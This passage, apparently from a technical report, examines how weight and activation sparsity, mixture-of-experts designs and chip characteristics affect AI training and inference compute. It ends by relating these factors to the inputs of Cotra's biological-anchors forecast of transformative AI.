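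The same approach works on a small transformer. *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports results similar to magnitude pruning at up to 85% sparsity in a model with 60 million parameters. The share of weights kept in each layer may matter more than which weights they are. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), a study of small image classifiers, winning tickets did best overall, but in two of the designs, shuffling the connections within each layer gave comparable accuracy.

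Finding a ticket also takes more compute than it saves in one training run. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, reducing a network to 11% of its weights takes ten rounds of training. Even if chips skipped every removed weight, those rounds would use about 4.5 times the compute of one dense run. The search could save compute overall only if developers reused the ticket many times.

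### How loss depends on the remaining weights

Pruning during an ordinary training run avoids the repeated rounds. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, measured what it achieves in 48 runs with language models and 112 with image models. They trained each sparse model densely for the first quarter of the run, pruned it gradually over the middle half, and kept the remaining connections fixed for the last quarter. The loss followed the formula

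loss = [a × (1 − S)^b + c] ÷ N^d + (e ÷ D)^f + g

where S is the share of weights removed, N is the number left, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Sparsity appears only in the first term. Removing a given share of weights is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of remaining weights by a fixed factor, however much data the model sees. For language models, this factor is 1.6 at 50% sparsity, 2.2 at 75% and 2.6 at 87.5%.

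A model with 75% sparsity therefore performs like a dense model with 2.2 times its remaining number of weights, but it began training with four times its remaining number. The table compares the compute needed to train each sparse model with that of a dense model of equal quality, using Frantar and colleagues' schedule. A value of 1 is the compute needed to train a dense model with N weights on the same data.

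| Weights removed | Dense model of equal quality | Sparse model, zeros skipped | Sparse model, zeros not skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 87.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 8 |

Pruning during training therefore saves about 14% of training compute at 50% sparsity and almost nothing at 75%, and it increases training compute at 87.5%. These figures assume a chip that skips every zero as soon as it appears. On a chip that skips none, the sparse model always takes more compute than an equally good dense one.

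Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Journey Matters* that the usual scaling law for dense models also predicts the loss of pruned models if the law's parameter count, N, is averaged over the whole training run. Training compute depends on the same average, so a sparse model and a dense model that reach the same loss with the same amount of data need the same training compute, although the sparse model ends up smaller.

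In their largest test, Jin and colleagues pruned a model with 1.14 billion parameters to half its size over 144 billion tokens. They compared it with a dense model that had as many parameters as the pruned model had on average during training. The two models had almost the same prediction error (2.44 for the pruned model and 2.46 for the dense one) and the same average benchmark score, but the dense model had 1.34 times as many parameters as the final pruned model. At 80% sparsity, the highest level they tested, the final pruned model was half the size of an equally good dense one.

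Frantar and colleagues' results closely match this rule at 75% sparsity, where the sparse model averages 2.1 times its final number of weights over training and performs like a dense model 2.2 times its final size. At 87.5% sparsity, the rule predicts a factor of 3.6 but the measured factor is only 2.6, so the rule seems to fail for very sparse models.

Neither team showed that pruning made training faster. Jin and colleagues multiplied the removed weights by zero instead of skipping them, so their runs at 80% sparsity may have used up to five times the compute they report.

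### Training sparse from the start

A model that is sparse from its first training step avoids the computation of a dense phase. In dynamic sparse training, the number of connections stays fixed while their positions change. Every hundred steps or so, the program deletes the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections, often at random.

*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the new connections disrupt language models. The usual training algorithm sets the size of each weight's updates from its past gradients. A new weight has no past gradients, so its first update is about three times the intended size, and the loss jumps. Xiao and colleagues solved this by making a new weight's first updates small and increasing their size over about ten steps. Their sparse model with 1 billion parameters reached a perplexity of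 15.61, compared with 15.56 for a dense one.

Sparsity still lowers quality when the network's full size stays the same. In Xiao and colleagues' tests of a 350-million-parameter model, perplexity rose from 21.6 with half the connections to 25.9 with a tenth of them. Larger models lost less quality. The method reduced the memory needed for training, but faster training depends on chips and software that can skip scattered zeros.

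Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, report a much larger benefit from sparsity when developers run short of text and have to repeat it. They fitted a scaling law to 500 runs with up to 2.6 billion different tokens, repeated up to 16 times. By this law, 16 passes through the same text help a dense model about as much as one pass through 5.3 times as much new text. For a model with half its connections, the figure is about 7.1 times. Sparse models could match the best dense ones with an eighth to a tenth of the training compute.

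That saving is probably too high for most forecasts. It is calculated at the lowest loss that any dense model can reach with a fixed amount of text. Near this limit, more compute hardly improves a dense model, so matching even a slightly lower loss would take far more compute. A developer who accepted a slightly higher loss would save less. The larger examples, with 13 and 130 billion different tokens, also extend the law 5 to 50 times beyond the experiments. If the count leaves out multiplications by zero, an eightfold saving at 60% sparsity would fall to about threefold on a chip that performs them.

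### The brain's wiring

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Connecting every neuron to every other would take about 10²² links, so the brain's connection density is 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, far lower than in any pruned language model.

This is mainly because there is no room for more wiring. Human cortex holds about 7 × 10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre, by the figures Lennie used. At that density, 10²² synapses would fill a cube 24 metres on each side, not counting the longer fibres they would need. Long connections already take up much of a large brain. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites a comparison of 59 mammal species in which the volume of white matter, the tissue that carries long-distance fibres, grows as the volume of grey matter to the power 1.23. Doubling the grey matter therefore multiplies the white matter by about 2.3.

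Nearby neurons are much more densely connected than average. A cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 40,000 neurons, which makes 1.6 billion possible links. If all its synapses joined different pairs of these neurons, 44% of the possible links would exist. The true figure is lower, because many synapses come from neurons farther away and some pairs share several. But even if only a tenth of the synapses joined different local pairs, the density would be about 4%, at least 400,000 times the average for the whole brain.

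Networks that engineers call dense have missing links by this measure too. A network of 100 layers of equal size, each connected only to the next, has about 1% of all possible links.

The brain also prunes. Children have many more synapses than adults and lose the surplus as they grow up. This resembles gradual pruning, but it explains very little of the brain's low density. Even if a child had ten times as many synapses as an adult, the density of the child's brain would be at most 10⁻⁶. In this respect, the brain is more like a network that starts sparse and keeps changing its connections than like a dense network that has been pruned.

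A forecaster doesn't need to correct a brain-based compute estimate for this low density, because the estimate counts only synapses that exist.

### Training compute and running costs

Pruning a finished model, like applying a threshold to one, saves none of the compute already used to train it. Frantar and colleagues compared pruning finished image models with training sparse ones from scratch, which they did by pruning during training. If the dense model already existed, pruning it to 50% or 75% sparsity took less than a quarter of the data needed to train an equally good sparse model from scratch. If they also counted the data used to train the dense model, training from scratch took about a quarter as much data as training a dense model and then pruning it.

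Pruning saves more compute when people use the model than when it is trained. Jin and colleagues calculated the compute needed to train a model and then process 100 trillion tokens with it. A dense model with 23.5 billion parameters would use 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model pruned during training to 14 billion parameters would reach the same loss and use 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 31% less, provided that chips skip the zeros. About three-quarters of that saving comes from running the model.

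Pruning a model after training should therefore change a forecast of training compute very little. Training a sparse model from the start could reduce the compute needed both to train and to run it. But the evidence for a large training saving comes from a fitted law for scarce data, so a forecaster has less reason to rely on it than on the measured savings of mixture-of-experts models.

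## What hardware can and cannot gain from sparsity

Developers pay for chip time, which sparsity rarely cuts by as much as it cuts the number of operations. Cetin and colleagues' sparse model, for example, ran only modestly faster. Much of this gap arises because today's chips multiply numbers in blocks and often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them.

### Zeros and blocks

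GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, have special circuits, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, for multiplying matrices. A Tensor Core multiplies a small block from one matrix by a small block from another in one instruction. It is fast because it treats every number in a block the same way and never checks for zeros, so a program can skip a block only if every number in it is zero.

Scattered zeros seldom fill a whole block of weights. If 90% of a matrix's weights are zero in random positions, the chance that all 256 weights in a given 16 by 16 block are zero is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. With 99% zeros, the chance is still only 8%, so a chip that can skip only all-zero blocks of this size would perform 92% of the multiplications when only 1% are needed.

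The alternative is to store only the non-zero weights with their positions and process them one at a time. The program then has to read the positions and look up the matching inputs, which may be far apart in memory. If a fraction f of the operations remains and each takes c times as long as it would in a dense multiplication, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (c × f)

This method saves time only if f is below 1 ÷ c. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* reports a speed-up of less than four times after removing 95% of the weights, which implies that c was more than 5. On a GPU, c can be much larger because the sparse program does not use the Tensor Cores.

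MoE models avoid this problem, since each expert is a dense block of weights. But each expert also has to receive enough tokens, because smaller multiplications use less of the chip's speed. If a GPU processes four texts of 2,048 tokens each during training and the router sends each token to 2 of 32 experts, each expert gets 512 tokens on average. With 96 experts, each gets 171. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating all the experts' work as one large multiplication can overstate the chip's efficiency by up to ten times.

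### Operations per byte

Fetching numbers from memory also takes energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives a figure of up to about 64,000 times as much energy for fetching two numbers as for adding them. Chips reduce the energy per addition by using each number many times after fetching it. At the 64,000 figure, if a chip uses the two numbers in 1,000 additions, fetching them still takes about 64 times as much energy as the additions. Cutting the 1,000 additions to 50 would then save only about 1.5% of the total energy, because the chip would still fetch the same numbers.

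The same imbalance affects speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. Whether bandwidth or arithmetic limits a computation depends on this ratio:

operations per byte = FLOP performed ÷ bytes moved from memory

A chip has a corresponding ratio, its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. If a computation does fewer operations per byte than this ratio, the arithmetic units wait for data. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion dense FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 1,125 operations per byte.

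When a B200 generates text for a single user, it reads every active weight once per token and performs two operations with it. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip performs four operations per byte read. Its arithmetic units could do about 280 times as many operations in the time it takes to read the weights. In describing its newest chip, Rubin, Nvidia also calls memory the fundamental limit when a model is generating text.

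For a single user, sparsity saves time mainly by letting the chip read fewer weights. Serbin and colleagues' predictor could therefore speed up text generation even though the arithmetic units were mostly idle. Skipping the same multiplications after reading all the weights would have saved almost no time.

### Why batches weaken the saving from experts

Servers raise the number of operations per byte by batching, which means processing tokens from many requests together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the batch. A dense model with 4-bit weights performs 4n operations per byte for a batch of n tokens, so about 280 tokens are enough to keep a B200's arithmetic units busy.

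An MoE model benefits less because different tokens choose different experts. If each token picks k of E experts at random, the share of experts that a batch of n tokens needs is

share needed = 1 − (1 − k ÷ E)ⁿ

Kimi K2 uses 8 of its 384 experts, or 2.1%, for each token. Different tokens can use different experts, so a batch of 32 tokens uses 49% of them and a batch of 256 uses 99.5%. At that batch size the chip has to read almost the whole model, although each token still uses only 3.1% of the parameters.

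The table compares Kimi K2 with an imaginary dense model that has the same 1.04 trillion parameters. Both run on a server with eight B200s, which has a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Each time is how long the server takes to read the weights or do the arithmetic, whichever is longer, when generating one new token per request. The times assume 4-bit weights and every chip running at its peak speed.

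| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts needed | Kimi K2 | Dense model of the same size | Speed-up from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.25 ms | 8.1 ms | 32 times |
| 32 | 49% | 4.0 ms | 8.1 ms | 2 times |
| 256 | 99.5% | 8.1 ms | 8.1 ms | none |
| 1,024 | 100% | 8.1 ms | 30 ms | 3.6 times |
| 9,000 | 100% | 8.2 ms | 260 ms | 32 times |

Sparsity gives its full saving at both ends of the table. With one token, the server reads only the chosen experts. With 256, it reads nearly every weight of either model, and memory speed limits both. In larger batches, arithmetic starts to limit the dense model, but Kimi K2 needs so little arithmetic per token that this happens only at about 9,000 tokens.

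Real servers are slower than this, since the calculation leaves out attention and communication between chips. The chip also has to read each request's stored attention keys and values separately, however large the batch is. Tokens from similar texts may share more experts than they would if experts were chosen at random, which would preserve more of the saving in medium-sized batches.

Large batches also make each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a November benchmark of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 per user. The 90th-percentile wait for the first token rose from 0.2 to 9.2 seconds.

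Training doesn't have this conflict, because nobody is waiting for individual tokens and a training step can process millions of them. The FLOP savings from unused experts are therefore easier to obtain in training than in a chat service with moderate traffic.

### 2:4 sparsity on Nvidia chips

Nvidia's Tensor Cores have supported one form of weight sparsity, called 2:4 sparsity, since the Ampere generation of 2020. At most two of every four consecutive weights may be non-zero. If four weights are 0.9, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.05, a developer could keep 0.9 and −0.4, set the others to zero, and store the two kept weights with their positions, first and third. The Tensor Core uses those positions to select the first and third of the four matching inputs.

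Every group has the same number of stored weights, so the blocks stay regular. As *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains, the core does half as many multiplications for a given matrix, which doubles its theoretical peak speed. The fixed pattern also limits which zeros the chip can skip. If half the weights in a matrix are zero at random, 31% of the groups of four have too many non-zero weights to fit the pattern. A matrix with 90% zeros may fit, but it runs no faster than one with 50%.

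Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, lists further restrictions. Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse, and its groups of four must lie along the dimension that the multiplication sums over. This complicates training because the forward pass sums over a layer's inputs, while the backward pass uses the same weights but sums over the layer's outputs. Weights that fit the pattern in one direction may not fit it in the other.

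Storing positions also reduces the saving in memory. Each position takes two bits, which averages one bit for every original weight. An 8-bit matrix therefore shrinks to 5 bits per original weight and a 4-bit matrix to 3. If reading weights is the bottleneck, 2:4 sparsity can give a speed-up of at most 1.6 for the 8-bit matrix and 1.33 for the 4-bit matrix.

Qin timed the matrix multiplications in the linear layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three Nvidia GPUs. The first two columns of figures show the speed-up from adding 2:4 sparsity to the weights without changing their precision. The last column shows the speed of a sparse 16-bit multiplication relative to a dense 8-bit one, though the two have the same advertised speed.

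| GPU (generation) | Added to 8-bit | Added to 4-bit | Sparse 16-bit relative to dense 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S (Ada) | 1.65 | – | 0.89 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 1.42 | – | 0.74 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | 1.33 | 1.40 | 0.84 |

All the speed-ups are less than twofold, and the gain for a whole model is even smaller because attention and other parts of the model don't speed up when the weights are sparse. On the H100, a sparse 8-bit model processed prompts 27% faster than the dense version, with about the same accuracy on school mathematics problems.

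The last column matters more to a developer still using 16-bit numbers. Switching to dense 8-bit numbers gives a larger speedup than adding 2:4 sparsity and introduces much less error. In Qin's tests, sparse 16-bit multiplications had 5 to 16 times the error of dense 8-bit ones. So 2:4 sparsity is worth considering only once a model uses the lowest precision its chip supports.

Even then, the model needs retraining. Qin found that pruning to 2:4 without retraining made the model unusable. Perplexity recovered within 250 million tokens of retraining, but mathematical reasoning stayed far below that of Sparse-Llama, which other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens. Blackwell's 4-bit mode requires a different pattern, which keeps two adjacent pairs out of every four, and Qin's retraining did not recover usable reasoning with that pattern. These drawbacks may explain why so few people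 use the feature. The maintainers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, removed support for it in 2026.

### Advertised FLOP/s and the newest chips

Nvidia's specifications often give speeds that assume 2:4 sparsity. The H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, with a note that the figure includes sparsity. The dense figure is half that. For 16-bit numbers, the figures are 1,979 trillion with sparsity and 989 trillion without.

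Using a chip's sparse peak instead of its dense peak doubles an estimate of training compute. If a developer runs 1,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak, the chips perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who applies the same 40% to the sparse peak gets 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nvidia advertises up to 50 petaFLOP/s for its Rubin GPU on inference with 4-bit numbers (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s). The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* label this a figure with sparsity and list 35 petaFLOP/s for training. If 35 petaFLOP/s is the dense rate, the inference figure overstates dense speed by 43%. With memory that delivers 22 terabytes per second, Rubin could then perform about 1,600 dense operations per byte, compared with the B200's 1,125. Its memory is 2.8 times as fast as the B200's, but a single request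 would leave an even larger share of its arithmetic units idle.

Rubin also applies 2:4 sparsity to attention, where the zeros depend on the input. The chip compares the query with all the keys as usual. It then compresses the scores to the 2:4 pattern, calculates attention weights only for the scores it kept, and multiplies those weights by the values. Developers don't have to prune the model's weights. ServeTheHome's coverage of Nvidia's presentation at the 2026 Hot Chips conference describes this "adaptive sparsity" as the next step after lower-precision numbers.

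The method can remove only about a quarter of the operations in these two multiplications, because it halves the work of combining the values but not the roughly equal work of comparing queries with keys. The chip also has fewer exponentials to calculate. Nvidia calls the method safe, and Qin's results give some support for that. Of all the matrices Qin tested, attention weights came closest to matching the accuracy of lower-precision dense formats. Keeping the two largest scores in every four often helped a model retrieve facts from long texts, but it never improved mathematical reasoning.

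### MOSAIC: the best sparsity on a real cluster

Training batches are large enough to keep arithmetic units busy, but a very sparse model can still train slowly because its experts are spread across many chips. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon built MOSAIC, a framework for choosing a model to suit a particular cluster and training period rather than a fixed number of FLOP.

MOSAIC combines a scaling law with a model of cluster speed. The scaling law comes from roughly 150 training runs of MoE models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters. It predicts loss from the total number of parameters, the number of training tokens, expert size, and sparsity, measured by parameters. The speed model adds up measured times for each type of calculation and data transfer, then searches for the fastest way to divide the work among the chips.

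Model designs differ in utilisation, the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes into operations the model requires (useful FLOP). A cluster can therefore perform more useful FLOP in a given time with some designs than with others. Ordinary scaling laws start from a fixed number of useful FLOP, so they treat utilisation as the same for every model.

With a fixed budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity rose, up to the sparsest model in the range, at 98.5%. Sarkar and colleagues then asked whether 32 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could perform that much training in five days. At peak speed the GPUs would perform about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in that time, so the model would need a utilisation of about 10.6%. No arrangement of the work reached that utilisation beyond 96% sparsity. When every design had the same GPUs and five days, a design of intermediate sparsity had the lowest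 loss, 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design.

Utilisation falls partly because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results have to travel back. A model with more stored parameters must also be split among more chips, and with more experts, each one gets fewer tokens. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one. Splitting experts into smaller ones had a larger effect, with the finest split taking 2.66 times as long as the coarsest.

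A penalty of 1.7 would reduce a compute multiplier of 7 to about 4 when measured in chip time. This is a rough estimate, because the penalty comes from comparing sparse models with each other, not with a dense model.

For a larger search, Sarkar and colleagues assumed 256 GPUs and 20 days. The best design had 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion, a sparsity of 95.6%. It used 2 of 96 experts for each token. Its predicted utilisation was 12.4%, so it would perform 1.23 × 10²³ useful FLOP. A design with 32 experts would perform 1.94 × 10²³ on the same cluster but reach a higher loss, so the model that makes the fullest use of the chips isn't always the best choice.

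The best level of sparsity hardly changed with the amount of training compute. It stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3% for clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs training for 10 to 40 days. At these levels, a model uses about 3.7–8.5% of its parameters for each token. Five of the eight open models compared earlier, from DeepSeek-V3 to K2-Horizon, fall in this range, and the other three are slightly sparser.

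To test the predictions, Sarkar and colleagues trained four of the designs, the largest with 250 billion parameters. MOSAIC had ranked their utilisation correctly. The runs also showed that comparisons between models can depend on whether compute is measured in useful FLOP or chip time. For most of the training, a model with 126 billion total parameters had a lower loss than the 250-billion-parameter model at the same number of useful FLOP. But the larger model made better use of the chips, and towards the end of training it had a lower loss for the same chip time.

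However, MOSAIC seems to overstate the penalty for sparsity. It predicted that the 250-billion-parameter model, the sparsest of the four, would reach 60% of the highest utilisation among them, but the model reached 84%. The best real design may therefore be sparser than the one MOSAIC selected. The larger search also extrapolates the scaling law to about 150 times the compute of the largest run on which the law is based. The search's results apply to servers with eight closely connected GPUs and to one software package. Faster connections between more chips, or better software for exchanging tokens, would favour sparser models.

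### Chips that skip scattered zeros

Some companies have designed chips that can skip zeros even when the zeros don't form a pattern. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, with memory next to the arithmetic units. The company lists its third-generation wafer as having 44 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, more than 300 times the combined bandwidth of eight B200s. The chip doesn't send zeros to its cores, which begin a multiplication when a non-zero number arrives.

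Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues tested this on a language model in *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024). They removed up to 70% of the weights of Llama 2 7B and trained it further on Cerebras machines. The training speed-up was close to what they would expect from the fraction of weights removed. When they ran their sparse models on other hardware, the speed-up was at most 3 times on CPUs and 1.7 times on GPUs.

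Even a chip that skips every zero can't save more than the sparse model allows. By Frantar and colleagues' results, that limit is only about 14% of training compute when half the weights are pruned during training. Better hardware could gain more from activation sparsity like that in Cetin and colleagues' model, because a GPU turns little of it into saved time.

Cerebras has found customers, but probably more for its fast memory than for its handling of zeros. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that it now runs models for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis describes it as an option for services that need extremely fast responses, such as live voice conversations. These services can't wait for large batches, so they benefit from fast memory even if the model is dense. However, each wafer holds little memory relative to the size of large models. With 4-bit weights, Kimi K2 takes up 520 gigabytes, which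 would fill 12 wafers before the system stored anything else.

Neuromorphic chips work more like the brain. They are event-driven, meaning a core does nothing until a message arrives from another unit. The core then looks up the connections from that unit, updates the receiving units, and sends messages only from those that become active. Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2, a research chip from Dresden and Manchester with about 150 small processors, both work this way. A silent unit therefore causes almost no work elsewhere, like a silent neuron in the cortex.

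The results on language models are promising but small-scale. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters, about 1/2,800 as many as Kimi K2. Its weights are mostly limited to −1, 0 and 1, so that additions and subtractions replace multiplications. Their preliminary measurements showed up to three times the throughput and half the energy use of transformer models on a small GPU made for portable devices. The comparison changes the model as well as the chip, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from skipping silent units.

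*Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues, 2023) describes the first language model run on SpiNNaker 2. The model is a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, and its units send a message only when their value passes a threshold. It matched the LSTM, a recurrent design that transformers have replaced in most language models. The chip used much less energy than conventional hardware when processing one input at a time. Neither study shows that a neuromorphic chip can run a model like those behind current AI services, let alone train one.

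Dense GPUs still have the advantage when many requests arrive together or when a developer is training a large model. The chip can then read each weight once and use it for thousands of tokens, so fetching data takes much less energy and time per token. An event-driven chip has to look up connections for each message, and at high levels of activity this takes longer than multiplying everything. GPUs also have much more memory than these chips, along with software that developers have tuned for years. SemiAnalysis finds that GPUs do very well at high throughput and less well when one user needs an immediate answer.

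GPUs and Cerebras chips are becoming easier to compare. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College London that runs realistic tasks on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. The research team reports that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. Neuromorphic chips have yet to reach this market. Peake's list of designs in large-scale use includes GPUs, Google's and Amazon's AI chips, Cerebras and Groq, but no neuromorphic chip.

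### The Inference Performance Index

If memory and communication limit a chip's output, its FLOP/s can be a poor measure of how many people it can serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their arithmetic, their memory and the connections between chips. The index estimates how much work each chip can do on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, as a multiple of what Nvidia's GB300 can do.

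Nexithon Technologies reports that, on this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Comparing the two by FLOP/s would therefore underestimate the GB300's advantage in inference by a factor of about ten.

Faster memory explains only part of the difference, since the GB300's bandwidth is about 2.4 times the H100's. The amount of memory probably matters more for large sparse models. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, and Kimi K2's weights take up 520 of them at 4 bits each, which leaves 120 for the keys and values of users' requests. Eight chips of the GB300's generation have about 2,140 gigabytes, which leaves about 1,600, or 13 times as much. The newer server can therefore hold many more requests at once and use an expert's weights for more tokens each time it reads them from memory.

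Connections between chips also have a large effect. Epoch AI's index gives a GPU in a closely connected group of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of one with the same silicon in a group of eight. The batch calculation for Kimi K2 suggests why. The model needs about 9,000 tokens in a batch to keep the arithmetic units busy, however many chips share its weights. Each chip must therefore store the keys and values of more than 1,100 requests in a group of eight, but only 125 in a group of 72.

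Better use of memory can raise capacity without any change in FLOP/s. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server with eight B300 GPUs, using 512 programming sessions at a time. According to Nexithon Technologies, adding shared storage for earlier context raised output per GPU-hour by 3.7 times. Without it, 60% of the server's prompt processing went to text it had already processed in the same session. The server had the same peak FLOP/s in both tests. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result.

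These differences also affect global totals: Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The factor of 25 between the GB300 and the H100 comes from modelling particular agentic tasks, so it would differ for short conversations or smaller AI models. It also doesn't apply to training, where large batches make FLOP/s, multiplied by a realistic utilisation, a much better guide.

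## How compute forecasts are built and where sparsity enters them

Some forecasts of AI progress start from the brain's compute and work out when developers could afford to train a similarly capable AI system. The best known is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defines it more precisely as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast as it does now.

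The forecast first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. It then estimates when somebody will be able to pay for the training, as methods improve, chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

### From brain compute to training compute

Cotra estimates the brain's compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range, and raises this to 10¹⁶ for a transformative model. Such a model might not need every human ability, which could cut the estimate by a factor of ten, but human designs tend to be around a hundred times less efficient than nature's. Her example is the eye, which is smaller than a camera, sees in more detail and takes less energy to make.

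Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. She assumes that a network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and that it runs 0.1 to 10 times per second. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chooses about 30, so a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses.

Training compute then follows from

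training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the model's run-time FLOP per second and P is its number of parameters. K is about 1,700 and α about 0.8, so K × P^α is the number of training samples. H is the length of one sample in seconds, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. For predicting the next word, this may be a second. For running a company, it could be years. The seconds are "subjective", meaning the time in which a person would take in the same amount of data, so running the model faster doesn't change the result.

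Cotra tries the formula on a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. With a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP/s and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Her printed sum has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives her answer.)

### The six anchors

The formula produces four of Cotra's six anchors. Three are neural network anchors that differ only in horizon length. They are dense-FLOP anchors because they treat the brain's estimated operations as those of an ordinary dense network. The fourth, the genome anchor, has a horizon of years and takes its parameter count from the size of the human genome. The other two, the lifetime and evolution anchors, estimate training compute without a parameter count.

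| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain compute from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Samples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Samples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
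| Neural network, long horizon | Samples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Compute of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The table follows Cotra's report; an explainer by Epoch AI gives slightly different medians and swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She raises this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people to learn the same thing. The median rises to 10²⁸ FLOP when she rules out amounts of compute that companies had already used without producing transformative AI. For the evolution anchor, she treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm whose brain performs 10,000 FLOP/s, and assumes 10²¹ of them were alive at any time over 10¹⁶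 seconds.

Cotra told Filan that the estimates for training compute span about 22 orders of magnitude. Horizon length is her largest source of uncertainty, and sparsity has no obvious effect on it.

### From training compute to a date

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by Tom Davidson, describes the rest of the model as two lines on a graph. One line is the compute needed to train the system, which falls as algorithms improve. The other is the compute developers use for their largest training runs, which rises over time. A developer can train the system once the lines cross.

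According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the required compute halves every two to three years and the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

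### The inputs that depend on sparsity

Sparsity affects the forecast at several steps, not only in the estimate of the brain's compute.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | How sparsity affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain compute | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | The figure leaves out synapses where no spike arrives |
| Adjustment for artificial systems | 10 times | It may already include compute that networks waste on zeros |
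| Run-time FLOP per parameter | About 30 per second | It is much lower in an MoE if P means total parameters |
| Training samples | 1,700 × P^0.8 | MoEs need more data per active parameter |
| Horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | No direct effect |
| Algorithmic progress | Halves the requirement every 2–3 years | The trend may include savings from MoEs |
| Price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years | Peak speeds that assume 2:4 sparsity make chips look twice as cheap |
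| Spending | Doubles every 2 years | No direct effect |

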